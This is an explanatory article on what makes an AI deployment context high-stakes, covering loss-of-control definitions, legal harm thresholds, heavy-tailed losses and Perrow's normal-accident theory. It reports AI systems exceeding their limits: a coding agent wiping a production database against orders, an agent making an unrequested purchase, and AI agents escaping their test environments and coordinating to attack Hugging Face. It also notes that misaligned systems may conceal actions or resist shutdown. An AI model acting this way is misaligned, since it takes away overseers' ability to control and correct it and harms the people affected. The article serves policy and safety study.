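# What makes a deployment context high-stakes for AI systems

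## What "high-stakes deployment context" means

A deployment context is the combination of what people use an AI system for and the setting in which they use it. Researchers and policymakers call a context high-stakes when a malfunction there could do severe harm and could spread before anyone can stop it. The label applies to the setting rather than the software, since the same language model can tidy up meeting notes in one office and issue commands to a power plant in another without any change to its code. Governments, armed forces and infrastructure operators need the label to decide where an AI system requires extra safeguards and where it should not be used at all.

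Later work has built on the definition in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The *Playbook* illustrates it with two military systems, one that only scans and transliterates archival documents and one that works inside an active targeting system. Although both are used in the military, only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context, because an error there can kill someone, while an error in the archive system garbles a line of an old record.

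A deployment context consists of a use case, such as gathering and processing information, and a specific environment, such as an intelligence agency. Judging the risk requires knowing both.

### The two conditions

Stix and colleagues set two conditions for a high-stakes context. First, people can reasonably expect malfunctions there to cause severe impacts. Second, the context has features, "such as high complexity and limited time to respond", that make a malfunction more likely to turn into a rapid and unavoidable cascading failure. In a cascading failure, the breakdown of one part overloads or disables others in turn. The second condition comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied how accidents unfold in complex technologies.

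The definition leaves room for interpretation. "Such as" means that complexity and short time are examples, so some other feature could also satisfy the escalation condition. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for a "reasonable expectation" of severe impact. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about the same hospital network, and the definition would not settle it. One open question in the paper's appendix is which metrics and parameters should decide whether a context is high-stakes.

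Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. For the first two, they drew on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of people losing control of AI. Twelve were concrete enough for a cost estimate, including two set in critical infrastructure and two in military settings. These scenarios are evidence of what researchers worry about, not of where accidents happen. They included AI research and development because AI companies and researchers were paying it growing attention, and some feared that AI systems that speed up AI research could set off runaway growth in capabilities.

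These examples do not fit the definition well. They are whole sectors, meaning environments without a use case, and the archive shows that a sector alone does not make a context high-stakes. It seems fairest to read the list as a guide to where to look first. That reading fits the paper's advice that decision-makers review environment and use case together before classifying anything.

### A definition made for loss of control

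Stix and colleagues wanted to know where AI systems pose a higher risk of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. Their definition of "high-stakes" is meant for that question, not for every purpose. Writers define loss of control differently, sometimes in ways that matter.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), part of a series governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, uses a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) broadens this to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible",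 which includes disasters that people eventually end. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is broader still and includes temporary loss of control.

Whether an incident counts as loss of control depends on the wording. In 2025 an AI coding system wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the Code of Practice covers this incident because the user could not reliably direct the system. The 2025 wording does not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues call an event of this size a "deviation" and reserve "loss of control" for events above a threshold of severity and persistence.

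In late 2025 they thought that no real event had yet crossed that threshold, but this is now out of date. Pistillo and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe the year's first series of real-world "bounded" loss-of-control incidents, which can do great damage but which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. All of them began with AI systems that the leading AI companies were running internally. AI research and development was the only entry on the 2025 list that no scenario from the literature review supported, but it now has the most direct support from real events.

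The definition makes no claim that AI systems break down more often in high-stakes contexts. Stix and colleagues say outright that the chances of a malfunction are "not necessarily higher" there. What rises is the harm that follows and the likelihood that the trouble spreads. As a rough formula:

chance of losing control = chance of a malfunction × chance that a malfunction, once under way, escalates beyond recovery

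A deployment context counts as high-stakes because of the escalation term and the size of the harm. Some high-stakes contexts may well raise the malfunction term too, since AI systems perform worse on unfamiliar inputs, but that term doesn't affect the classification. A context remains high-stakes even if the system has an excellent reliability record, and a buggy system doesn't make a context high-stakes.

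### Misalignment and pure malfunction

"Malfunction" here means any departure by an AI system from what its developers or deployers intended. Stix and colleagues divide it into misalignment and what they call pure malfunction.

A misaligned system has different goals from the ones people meant it to have, and therefore acts differently from how they intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It still navigated competently, but towards the wrong thing, because going to that spot and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training.

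In a pure malfunction, the system stops working as intended although its goals are not at fault. Stix and colleagues give the example of GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models. Users found that certain odd strings produced nonsense. When they asked what "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, they got an explanation of the word "distribute". The string was a single token, one of the units a model divides text into, and it was so rare that the model had never learned to use it.

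According to the paper, pure malfunctions would remain even if researchers solved alignment, and nobody can show in advance that a system will never have one, because such faults are usually unknown until they occur. Safeguards in a high-stakes context therefore cannot rely only on the system having good goals.

The kind of malfunction matters less to the stakes than one might think, at least at first. If an AI controller opens the wrong breaker on a power grid, the electrical consequences are the same whether the cause was a software fault or a wrong goal. But the event is harder to contain afterwards if the system is misaligned, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, such a system might supply false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown. A badly learned token would not lead to this behavior.

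Researchers disagree over whether loss of control requires a malfunction. Stix and colleagues treat malfunction as a necessary condition and find loss of control implausible without one. Bengio and colleagues also consider cases where somebody deliberately designs or instructs an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that less human control would be good. Stix and colleagues mention misuse only as one way malfunctions might arise. This covers a system hijacked by an intruder, because the system then departs from what its rightful deployer intended, but it doesn't cover a system whose deployer orders it to undermine human control. A system that obeys such an order is functioning as intended, so a definition that requires malfunction excludes this case.

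### Affordances and permissions

Two systems in the same deployment context can differ greatly in what they are able to do. Stix and colleagues use two further terms to describe this difference. Affordances are the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world, such as internet access, the ability to run code or a channel to other AI systems. Permissions are the actions that people have authorised it to take using those affordances.

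To publish on a social media site, a system needs both technical access and permission. It may be able to read posts there without being permitted to publish, and permission to publish is useless without a connection to the site. Some affordances also lead to others. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own level of privilege. Focusing on these external factors is practical because a deployer can decide today what to connect a system to, while researchers still disagree on which capabilities, and at what level, would let an AI system escape control.

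*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) considers a case in which an American intelligence agency uses an AI assistant to help classify documents. Someone has uploaded eleven pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Only some lines have a classification mark, perhaps because the scan was illegible. An analyst cleared only up to "secret" asks for a summary.

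The assistant could mistakenly mark every unmarked line top secret, which would lock away harmless material. It could also pass top-secret content to someone without the clearance, either by marking all those lines unclassified or by including them unmarked. It should propose tentative marks, send them to a human classifier, and leave those lines out of the summary until the human has decided.

For this job, the paper lists the affordances (the notes, the classification guide, properly marked documents for comparison, and networks at three levels of secrecy) and ten permissions. It then removes two of the permissions (editing the notes to add marks, and writing summaries from unmarked lines), which blocks every wrong response and leaves the right one available. The method applies least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives a program only the access its task requires.

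The case also complicates the archive example. Reading scanned pages for an intelligence agency is clerical work, much like transliterating old files, but one bad guess about an unmarked line could leak a state secret. The archive system in Stix and colleagues looks safe because it works "exclusively" on scanning and transliteration. If it also answered questions from staff, the risk would change even though the environment stayed the same.

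### The three factors in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues offer a second account of what makes a setting dangerous. More than 100 experts took part in their report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report uses "deployment environment" to mean the combination of a system's use case and its technical and institutional surroundings, which is roughly what Stix and her co-authors call the deployment context. The report names three factors that bear on loss of control.

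Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes the AI interacts with, such as energy grids, financial systems or cloud computing platforms. Access covers the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world, so it corresponds to affordances. For instance, an AI system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The term "permissions" means the same in both accounts.

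| | Stix and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use case plus surroundings | Deployment context | Deployment environment |
| What a failure would hit | Severe impacts, whatever their source | Criticality of the connected systems |
| Means of acting | Affordances, separate from the context | Access, a factor within the environment |
| Authority to act | Permissions, separate from the context | Permissions, a factor within the environment |
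| Complexity | Part of the definition | Not among the factors |
| Time to respond | Part of the definition | Not among the factors |

Bengio and colleagues credit their definition and all three factors to the Apollo Research report, and its lead author, Charlotte Stix, belonged to their writing group, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. The differences are more informative. The 2026 list treats access and permissions as part of the setting, so a deployer can make the setting safer by reducing them. But it leaves out how a failure spreads and how fast. Both ideas appear in the same report's chapter on reliability, which warns that errors can propagate from one AI agent to another and that agents leave people fewer chances to intervene.

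That is a loss, because speed and authority can cause problems separately. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists permissions that exceed the needs of the task as one hazard and operation faster than overseers can detect and intervene as another. Cutting a system's permissions doesn't slow the actions it can still take. A trading program that can only buy and sell can do so thousands of times before a supervisor notices.

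### High-stakes, safety-critical, high-risk

Writers use several related terms interchangeably with "high-stakes". Bengio and colleagues call medicine a high-stakes setting, and later refer to "strategic or safety-critical settings" such as financial services, energy management and scientific research. This is fine in ordinary English. A wrong diagnosis can kill a patient, and in one study they cite, AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. But the harm from a wrong diagnosis is usually limited to that patient, so it meets the severity condition without clearly meeting the escalation condition.

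"Safety-critical" is an engineer's term for a system or component whose failure could kill or injure people or damage the environment, such as a car's brakes. The term applies whether or not the failure spreads to other systems. In its strict sense, it excludes purely economic or political harm, even when that harm is severe. "High-risk" is a legal term in the European Union's AI Act, where it triggers duties for particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. An unfair rejection is serious for the applicant, but it is unlikely to set off a chain of other failures.

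*Deploying AI*, a section of the AI textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, uses "high-stakes" in its simplest sense. Its decision tree for choosing an AI technique branches first on whether the stakes are high or low. Stakes are low when errors have no severe consequences, as in a game or a video recommendation. They are high when people or the environment can be harmed, or when each decision consumes a large amount of resources. The distinction doesn't depend on complexity or response time. A low error rate doesn't guarantee low stakes either. Any one strange object on the road is improbable, but with millions of self-driving cars, some car will almost certainly encounter it.

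Poole and Mackworth's most useful example is a diagnostic aid. If it only reminds doctors of possibilities they might have forgotten, the stakes may be low. If doctors rely on it, the stakes are high. The hospital and the software can be identical in both cases, so the stakes depend on how the system is used, as they do with the archive and the targeting system. The example also comes closer to the escalation condition than the textbook's definition does, because a doctor with time to catch errors before they reach the patient keeps the stakes low. Poole and Mackworth are right to say only that such an aid "might" have low stakes. Bengio and colleagues note that users tend to trust confident-sounding output uncritically, and doctors on a busy ward can start relying on the aid without anyone changing the software or deciding to change its role.

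## How severe the consequences of a malfunction are

The severity of a malfunction depends on how many people it affects, how badly it affects each of them, and whether anyone can undo the harm. These factors vary independently. A wrong diagnosis can kill one patient, while a badly designed email assistant might make millions of people slightly more anxious. If a payment network fails for a day, the failure affects a whole country, but most people suffer only inconvenience and little of the harm remains a week later.

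Stix and colleagues use "persistence" to measure how hard it is to stop harm that is still going on, as distinct from undoing it afterwards. This includes how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing further damage and to halt any process it has already started. They compare stopping harm to catching a row of dominoes mid-fall, and undoing it to standing the fallen ones back up. A single fatal overdose has low persistence because it is over at once, even though the death is irreversible. A released virus has high persistence because it keeps spreading after someone has switched the AI system off.

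### What published scenarios would cost

Stix and colleagues charted loss-of-control scenarios from their literature review by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence. They counted a passage as a scenario if it described in detail how events led to an outcome, or argued in detail how an AI system could cause one. They counted a scenario as loss of control if it fitted any of four published definitions. The chart includes only the 12 scenarios that were concrete enough to price.

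Economic cost serves as a proxy for both the severity and the persistence of harm. The reasoning is that disasters cost more when they affect more people or harm them more, and that harm costs more the longer it lasts, as studies of blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises have found. The team matched the outcomes of half the scenarios to existing estimates and made its own rough calculations for the rest.

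In one scenario, AI systems cause long blackouts across Europe and the United States. The team assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand would go unmet for three months, priced each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000, and estimated the total cost at about $2.26 trillion. In another, an email assistant gradually makes people more anxious about writing to each other. The team assumed that an additional 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, would develop an anxiety disorder. At $2,305 each in extra medical costs, the total is $6.3 billion a year. The team estimated the cost of human extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that values each life at $50,000.

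The costs are so far apart that the chart uses a logarithmic scale, with $1 at 0 and $550 trillion at 100. An increase of about seven points means the cost is ten times higher.

The lower boundary on the chart comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies identified the incidents that most threaten the country. The agencies set the economic threshold for a "national-level event" at $100 million for hazards such as earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and at $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the higher figure for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which is 62 on their scale. A cyberattack in which an AI system wrecked $500 million worth of electrical equipment would therefore fall below that boundary, even though it would count as a national-level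 event under the 2011 threshold for physical infrastructure.

The result is three classes:

- Deviation covers events below the line that people can stop easily and cheaply. An example is OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something after its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. None of the 12 scenarios is in this class.
- Bounded loss of control, which people can still contain, has eight scenarios, including the blackouts and the email assistant.
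- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios are here, and all of them end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues call economic impact a tractable proxy that "may not be the perfect proxy", and suggest that later work could score harm to health or wellbeing instead. They also say that none of the boundaries is exact. Extinction may be overrepresented among the 12 because it is unusually easy to price. Most importantly, the published scenarios contain so little information about persistence that the team used the same dollar figure for both axes. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the chart can't show an event that is severe but quickly over, or mild but impossible to stop.

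Valuing a life at $50,000 causes a further problem, because it then takes 28,000 deaths to reach $1.4 billion. Anyone who applied the scale mechanically would have to call 20,000 deaths a minor deviation and rank them below the email assistant. Surely nobody on the team would do that, and they used the $50,000 figure only for extinction and for one of the pandemics.

They also infer from the empty lower end of the chart that "loss of control" doesn't refer to small events. This seems weak, because people who write about AI disasters choose large events to write about. The gap may reflect what gets published more than where a sensible boundary lies.

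### The thresholds in California and European law

California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), which regulates the developers of the largest AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

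The law also requires that the model give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user for the harm to count. If an AI controller mistakenly opened the wrong breakers and 60 people died in the blackout, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but the error would arguably not meet this condition if the system was still under human control.

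SB 53 also explicitly excludes a fall in a company's share price from property damage and exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which covers most American military uses. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that the law is aimed at catastrophe rather than at bias, misinformation or privacy. However, the threshold for reporting an incident is lower than the threshold for a catastrophic risk. If a developer loses control of a model and this injures even one person, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

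The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Death or serious harm to the health of one person is enough. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), draft guidance from the European Commission counts even a temporary impairment of a body function as serious harm to health.

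The Act doesn't rank these outcomes, but the reporting deadlines come close to ranking them, with the shortest for harm that reaches many people at once. According to RSM, an accounting and consulting network, the same draft gives the deadlines as generally 15 days, 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure or widespread violations of fundamental rights.

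| | Stix and colleagues | SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | AI Act, "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No head count; deaths enter as a cost | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | One death or one case of serious harm to health |
| Money | About $1.4 billion | More than $1 billion in property damage | Serious harm to property, with no amount |
| Reversibility | Persistence, measured by the same cost | Not a criterion | Required only for disruption of infrastructure |
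| Mild harm to many people | Adds up and can pass the threshold | Left out | Counts if it breaches fundamental rights obligations |

The scales differ partly because they serve different purposes. California's definition covers the risks developers should plan for, the European one covers the events companies should report, and the chart sorts hypothetical stories. Still, the same event can rate very differently on each scale. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act made this incident reportable, though future ones may not be. SB 53 also lists this kind of conduct, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that the incident caused 50 casualties or a billion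 dollars in damage.

### Why an average loss misleads

All of these scales grade one event at a time. An organisation that has already seen several malfunctions may prefer to calculate the average loss per malfunction. This works well for some kinds of loss but is badly misleading for others.

Loss distributions differ in how quickly large losses become rare. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model for losses of very uneven size, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible loss and a sets how quickly that chance falls as x grows. A low value of a means a heavy tail, in which huge losses are rare but not negligible.

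To find out how much of the total comes from the worst events, take the worst share p of them. These are the events with a loss above m × p^(−1/a). Adding up all the losses beyond that point and dividing by the sum of all losses gives

share of total loss = p^((a−1)/a)

as long as a is greater than 1. For the worst 1% of events, this is about 5% when a = 3 and about 46% when a = 1.2. In the second case, one event in a hundred does nearly half of all the damage.

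Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million and a = 1.2. Half of all malfunctions then cost less than $1.8 million. The average loss is $6 million, but 88% of malfunctions cost less than that. One in a hundred costs over $46 million, and one in ten thousand costs over $2.1 billion. With a = 3, the one-in-ten-thousand loss would be $22 million. An operator that has recorded a hundred malfunctions has only about a 2.5% chance of having seen a loss of $1 billion or more. The record will look reassuring, and its average will probably be too low, because it does not yet include the largest losses.

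If *a* is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the average of recorded losses never stabilizes, because every so often a new event is large enough to pull it up. Real losses have a limit, since a blackout can't cut off more customers than there are, but the average then depends mostly on that limit.

### The evidence from blackouts

Power grids have some of the best records for checking whether losses in a high-stakes setting follow this pattern. Carreras, Dobson and colleagues studied North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found a heavy tail. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) gives a North American exponent of 1.3 to 2.0 for the energy not delivered to customers, and reports values from 1.6 to 2.1 for New Zealand, China, Norway and Europe as a whole. These exponents describe the probability density,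 which falls one power faster than the tail formula above, so the North American range corresponds to an a of 0.3 to 1.0. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* gives an a of 1 for North America and concludes that large blackouts carry far more total risk than small ones.

How heavy the tail is remains uncertain. According to *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020), a simple fit to all the data on customers affected gives a tail exponent a between 0 and 1, which implies an infinite average, but modern methods that focus on the largest events clearly indicate a finite one. The conclusion that large blackouts dominate is safer, because it holds whether a is below 1 or slightly above it.

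Researchers also disagree about what causes the heavy tail. Carreras and colleagues attributed it to how grids develop over decades. Demand grows, engineers reinforce the most vulnerable lines, and the system stays close to its limits. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* questions this explanation because the waiting times between blackouts don't follow the exponential pattern that such a process should produce. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) explains that a mathematical model by Dobson and colleagues generates a power law only when the load on the grid is at a critical level. In the simulations in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), many networks either suffered a small blackout or collapsed completely, and only a small fraction of the blackouts followed a power law.

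*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* attributes the heavy-tailed distribution of blackout sizes, in which a few blackouts are far larger than the rest, to the similar distribution of city sizes. When part of a grid disconnects, the number of people who lose power depends mainly on the largest city in that part. The paper's model held for both synthetic networks and the German transmission grid.

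If the tail comes from running grids close to their limits, adding spare capacity should make very large blackouts rarer. If it comes from the size of cities, such blackouts will remain possible as long as very large cities exist.

None of these records involve AI, but they are relevant to an AI system that can switch parts of a grid on and off, because its mistakes would spread through the same network to the same cities. They are much weaker evidence about AI malfunctions elsewhere, which don't yet have a long enough history of losses to fit a curve to.

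### Risk matrices

Many organisations handle severity with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a priority such as "low" or "high" in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox pointed out that national and international standards had encouraged their use in areas from terrorism to highway construction, although little rigorous research had checked whether they improve decisions. He argued on mathematical grounds that a typical matrix can reliably rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

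One reason is that very different risks end up in the same cell. If the top severity category starts at $10 million, the $46 million loss and the $2.1 billion loss from the example above both count as "catastrophic". The problem is worst for heavy-tailed losses, where most of the damage comes from events in the top category.

A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a two-by-two matrix splits likelihood at 50% and loss at $50 million. A hazard with a 40% chance of a $35 million loss falls below both thresholds and is rated "low", although its expected loss is $14 million. A hazard with a 10% chance of a $65 million loss is rated "medium" because of its severity, but its expected loss is only $6.5 million. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more severe hazards are also less likely, as is common.

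Careful design makes a risk matrix a little more reliable. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's proof that a matrix's ranking agrees with the quantitative risks only under certain conditions. For example, a red cell must never share an edge with a green one. Even then, the ranking is guaranteed only between the highest and lowest categories. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on this work and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessment, using ranges of values and probability distributions.

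Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who uses matrices, agrees with most of the criticism but finds that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, draws decision-makers' attention to the top risks, and starts discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also objects that critics test matrices without the information people put into them, just as a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose doesn't show how people take the drug in real life.

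This is a fair defence of the matrix as a way to run a meeting. It is less convincing if the rating itself determines whether an AI system may run a water plant, because then the rating matters more than the discussion that produced it. But the quantitative alternative requires a loss distribution, and experts can't agree whether the average loss is finite even for blackouts, which have decades of data. For a new AI deployment, it is probably more honest to describe the worst credible outcome in terms of people, depth of harm and reversibility than to produce either a coloured cell or a precise expected loss. Whether likelihood should be considered at all is a separate question, which comes up again when the criteria are combined.

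### One model in many places

Thousands of organisations can run the same AI model, so their malfunctions may not be separate events, as this section has assumed so far. If the model has a fault, they all have it, and an input that triggers the fault in one place will tend to trigger it everywhere else. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Unlike a cascade, it doesn't require any connection between the sites.

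A malfunction is more severe when it affects many sites at once, because it could overwhelm the people who would normally catch and correct the errors. If 1,000 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each has a 1% chance of a serious error on a given day, they will average ten errors a day whether or not the errors are independent. Independent errors are a routine problem, since the daily total is almost never more than 25. If all the errors come from one shared fault, there are none on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 hospitals fail together on the remaining day.

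The correlation doesn't have to be perfect to matter. With n sites, an error chance of q and a correlation of r between any two sites, the variance of the daily total is

n × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For the 1,000 hospitals, a correlation of 0.1 raises the typical deviation from the average from 3 hospitals to about 32. The effect grows with the number of sites, so a correlation can be dangerous among five thousand hospitals even if it would be harmless among five.

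A backup also provides less protection when it runs the same model as the system it checks. If the first system makes errors in 1% of a hospital's prescriptions and an independent backup misses 1% of those errors, only one prescription in 10,000 still contains an error. A backup that runs the same model may miss nearly all of the first system's errors, leaving the error rate close to 1%.

For a malfunction to be this widespread, something has to trigger the fault in many places at about the same time. A rare string of text that confuses a model, like the one that confused GPT-3, would cause scattered errors if users came across it by chance. But a software update, a sudden change in the news or an attacker could trigger the fault for everyone at once. Ordinary software failed this way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows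 computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals.

The best recent evidence from AI that supposedly separate safeguards can fail together is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of them did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several non-profit groups filed against the leading AI companies, alleges that hundreds of agents escaped their protected environments inside OpenAI and that the company only discovered this days later. A complaint is one side's account, but the independent evaluator METR had already found in August that about 700 agents joined the attack.

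The attack is an imperfect example of a common-cause failure. METR found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, so some of them may have joined because of what other agents wrote rather than because they shared a fault. The agents were also all working inside one company, on one kind of task. The attack shows that large numbers of AI agents can go wrong together, but not how strongly errors correlate among unrelated customers of the same model.

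Buying from several suppliers may be a weaker remedy than it seems. When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, the company replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This is a defendant's argument, but if it is right, models from different companies share at least some weaknesses.

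Nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring the total harm from malfunctions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes AI agents that one organisation controls from agents that meet on a shared platform or on the open internet. On the open internet there is no central authority, failures occur across whole populations of agents, and no single organisation's controls can reach them. The study analyses how such failures could arise but does not measure how often they do.

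Legal thresholds are poorly suited to harm spread across many sites. Suppose the same fault kills two patients in each of 30 hospitals on the same day. An assessor who looked at any one hospital in advance would have had little reason to expect more than two deaths. The total of 60 is above the threshold of 50 in California's SB 53, but the deaths count together only if they arise from "a single incident", which the law doesn't define.

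## How complexity lets a malfunction spread

A shared fault can strike thousands of sites at once even if nothing connects them. A malfunction can also start in one place and travel, because one machine acts on what another produces and the people watching misread what is happening. Stix and colleagues name high complexity as a feature that makes this more likely, but the word has at least four meanings that matter for AI:

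- Environmental complexity is how varied, changeable and unpredictable the surroundings are. A delivery robot meets more of it in a hospital corridor than in a fenced-off warehouse aisle.
- Interactive complexity belongs to the larger system that the AI joins. It is high when the parts can affect each other in ways that operators did not expect and cannot quickly understand.
- Task complexity is how many steps, choices and competing aims a job involves.
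- Opacity is how hard it is to tell why a model produced a particular output.

A system can be complex in one way and simple in another. A chess program does a hard task with an opaque model, but it acts only on a chessboard, and nothing else depends on its moves. A rule that opens a valve when a tank gets hot is simple and transparent, but in a chemical plant it may start a chain of events that nobody foresaw.

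Interactive complexity affects where a malfunction can spread, so it most closely matches the escalation condition in the definition of a high-stakes context. Varied surroundings and hard tasks mainly make a malfunction more likely to start, and opacity makes it harder to diagnose.

### Grading the surroundings

In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed a detailed way to grade surroundings as part of ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), its framework for unmanned vehicles. ALFUS scores a vehicle on the difficulty of its missions, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from human operators. The environmental score is based on things an assessor can observe, such as terrain, visibility, moving objects and radio interference. Together, the scores place a vehicle on a scale from 0 (remote control) to 10 (full autonomy on the hardest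 missions in the harshest environments).

ALFUS rates a machine higher if it can operate in difficult surroundings. Someone judging a deployment needs to know what happens when the machine fails in those surroundings, so a high score for environmental difficulty should count against the deployment. ALFUS also lets users choose how to weight the measurements, so two teams could grade the same stretch of forest differently.

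Makers of self-driving cars use a boundary instead of a scale. This boundary, called the operational design domain, is the set of conditions that engineers build a system to work in, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Under the definitions of the engineering body SAE International, a highly automated car must be able to bring itself to a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside, when it can't continue within its domain. A deployer can therefore reduce environmental complexity without improving the AI, by keeping the system in the conditions its makers designed it for.

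The boundary only helps if somebody thought of the relevant condition and the system can detect it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) estimates that a robot vacuum cleaner could do a few hundred dollars of damage even with a malicious person steering it, but adds in a footnote that a similar robot became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. Few engineers would have specified that the robot should run only when nobody is asleep on the floor.

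Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, call this kind of gap incompleteness. AI models learn from part of the world and generalise poorly to the rest. Probably no one could list all the operating conditions for an agent that works on the open internet.

### Perrow's argument

A system's surroundings explain how a malfunction starts better than they explain how it spreads. The best-known theory of how malfunctions spread comes from Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) and rests on two distinctions.

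Interactions are linear when parts affect each other in an expected and visible order. If a station halfway along an assembly line breaks down, the later stations stop and everyone can see why. Interactions are complex when parts share space, power or heat, when feedback loops connect them, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's later summary of the theory, gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. A fault in one stage can then disturb another that seems unrelated.

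Coupling is tight when a process cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, only one method works, and there are few spare supplies or people. It is loose when there is slack, as in a university, which can find a substitute for an absent teacher, reverse a bad decision, or let students take courses in a different order. In practice, the difference is largely how much time people have to intervene.

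Perrow combined the distinctions in a chart and placed familiar systems on it:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the top right cell. The argument has five steps:

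1. Nothing that people build and run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all fail sometimes.
2. Builders therefore add safeguards such as backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with most failures one at a time.
3. Where interactions are complex, two or more small failures occasionally combine in a way that no designer anticipated. The combination defeats the safeguards and baffles the operators.
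4. Where coupling is also tight, the trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what it is.
5. Trying harder does not remove the possibility, because nobody can foresee every combination, and each new safeguard adds parts that can interact.

The last step is the most contentious, but counting the possible interactions gives it some support. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers can rule out most of these as harmless, but they can't test them all. Safeguards can also cause accidents. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

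Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common. He also called them system accidents, to distinguish them from component failure accidents, which are preventable and far more frequent. A dam collapse, for instance, is a component failure accident. The failure spreads because the coupling is tight, but how it happens is easy to understand.

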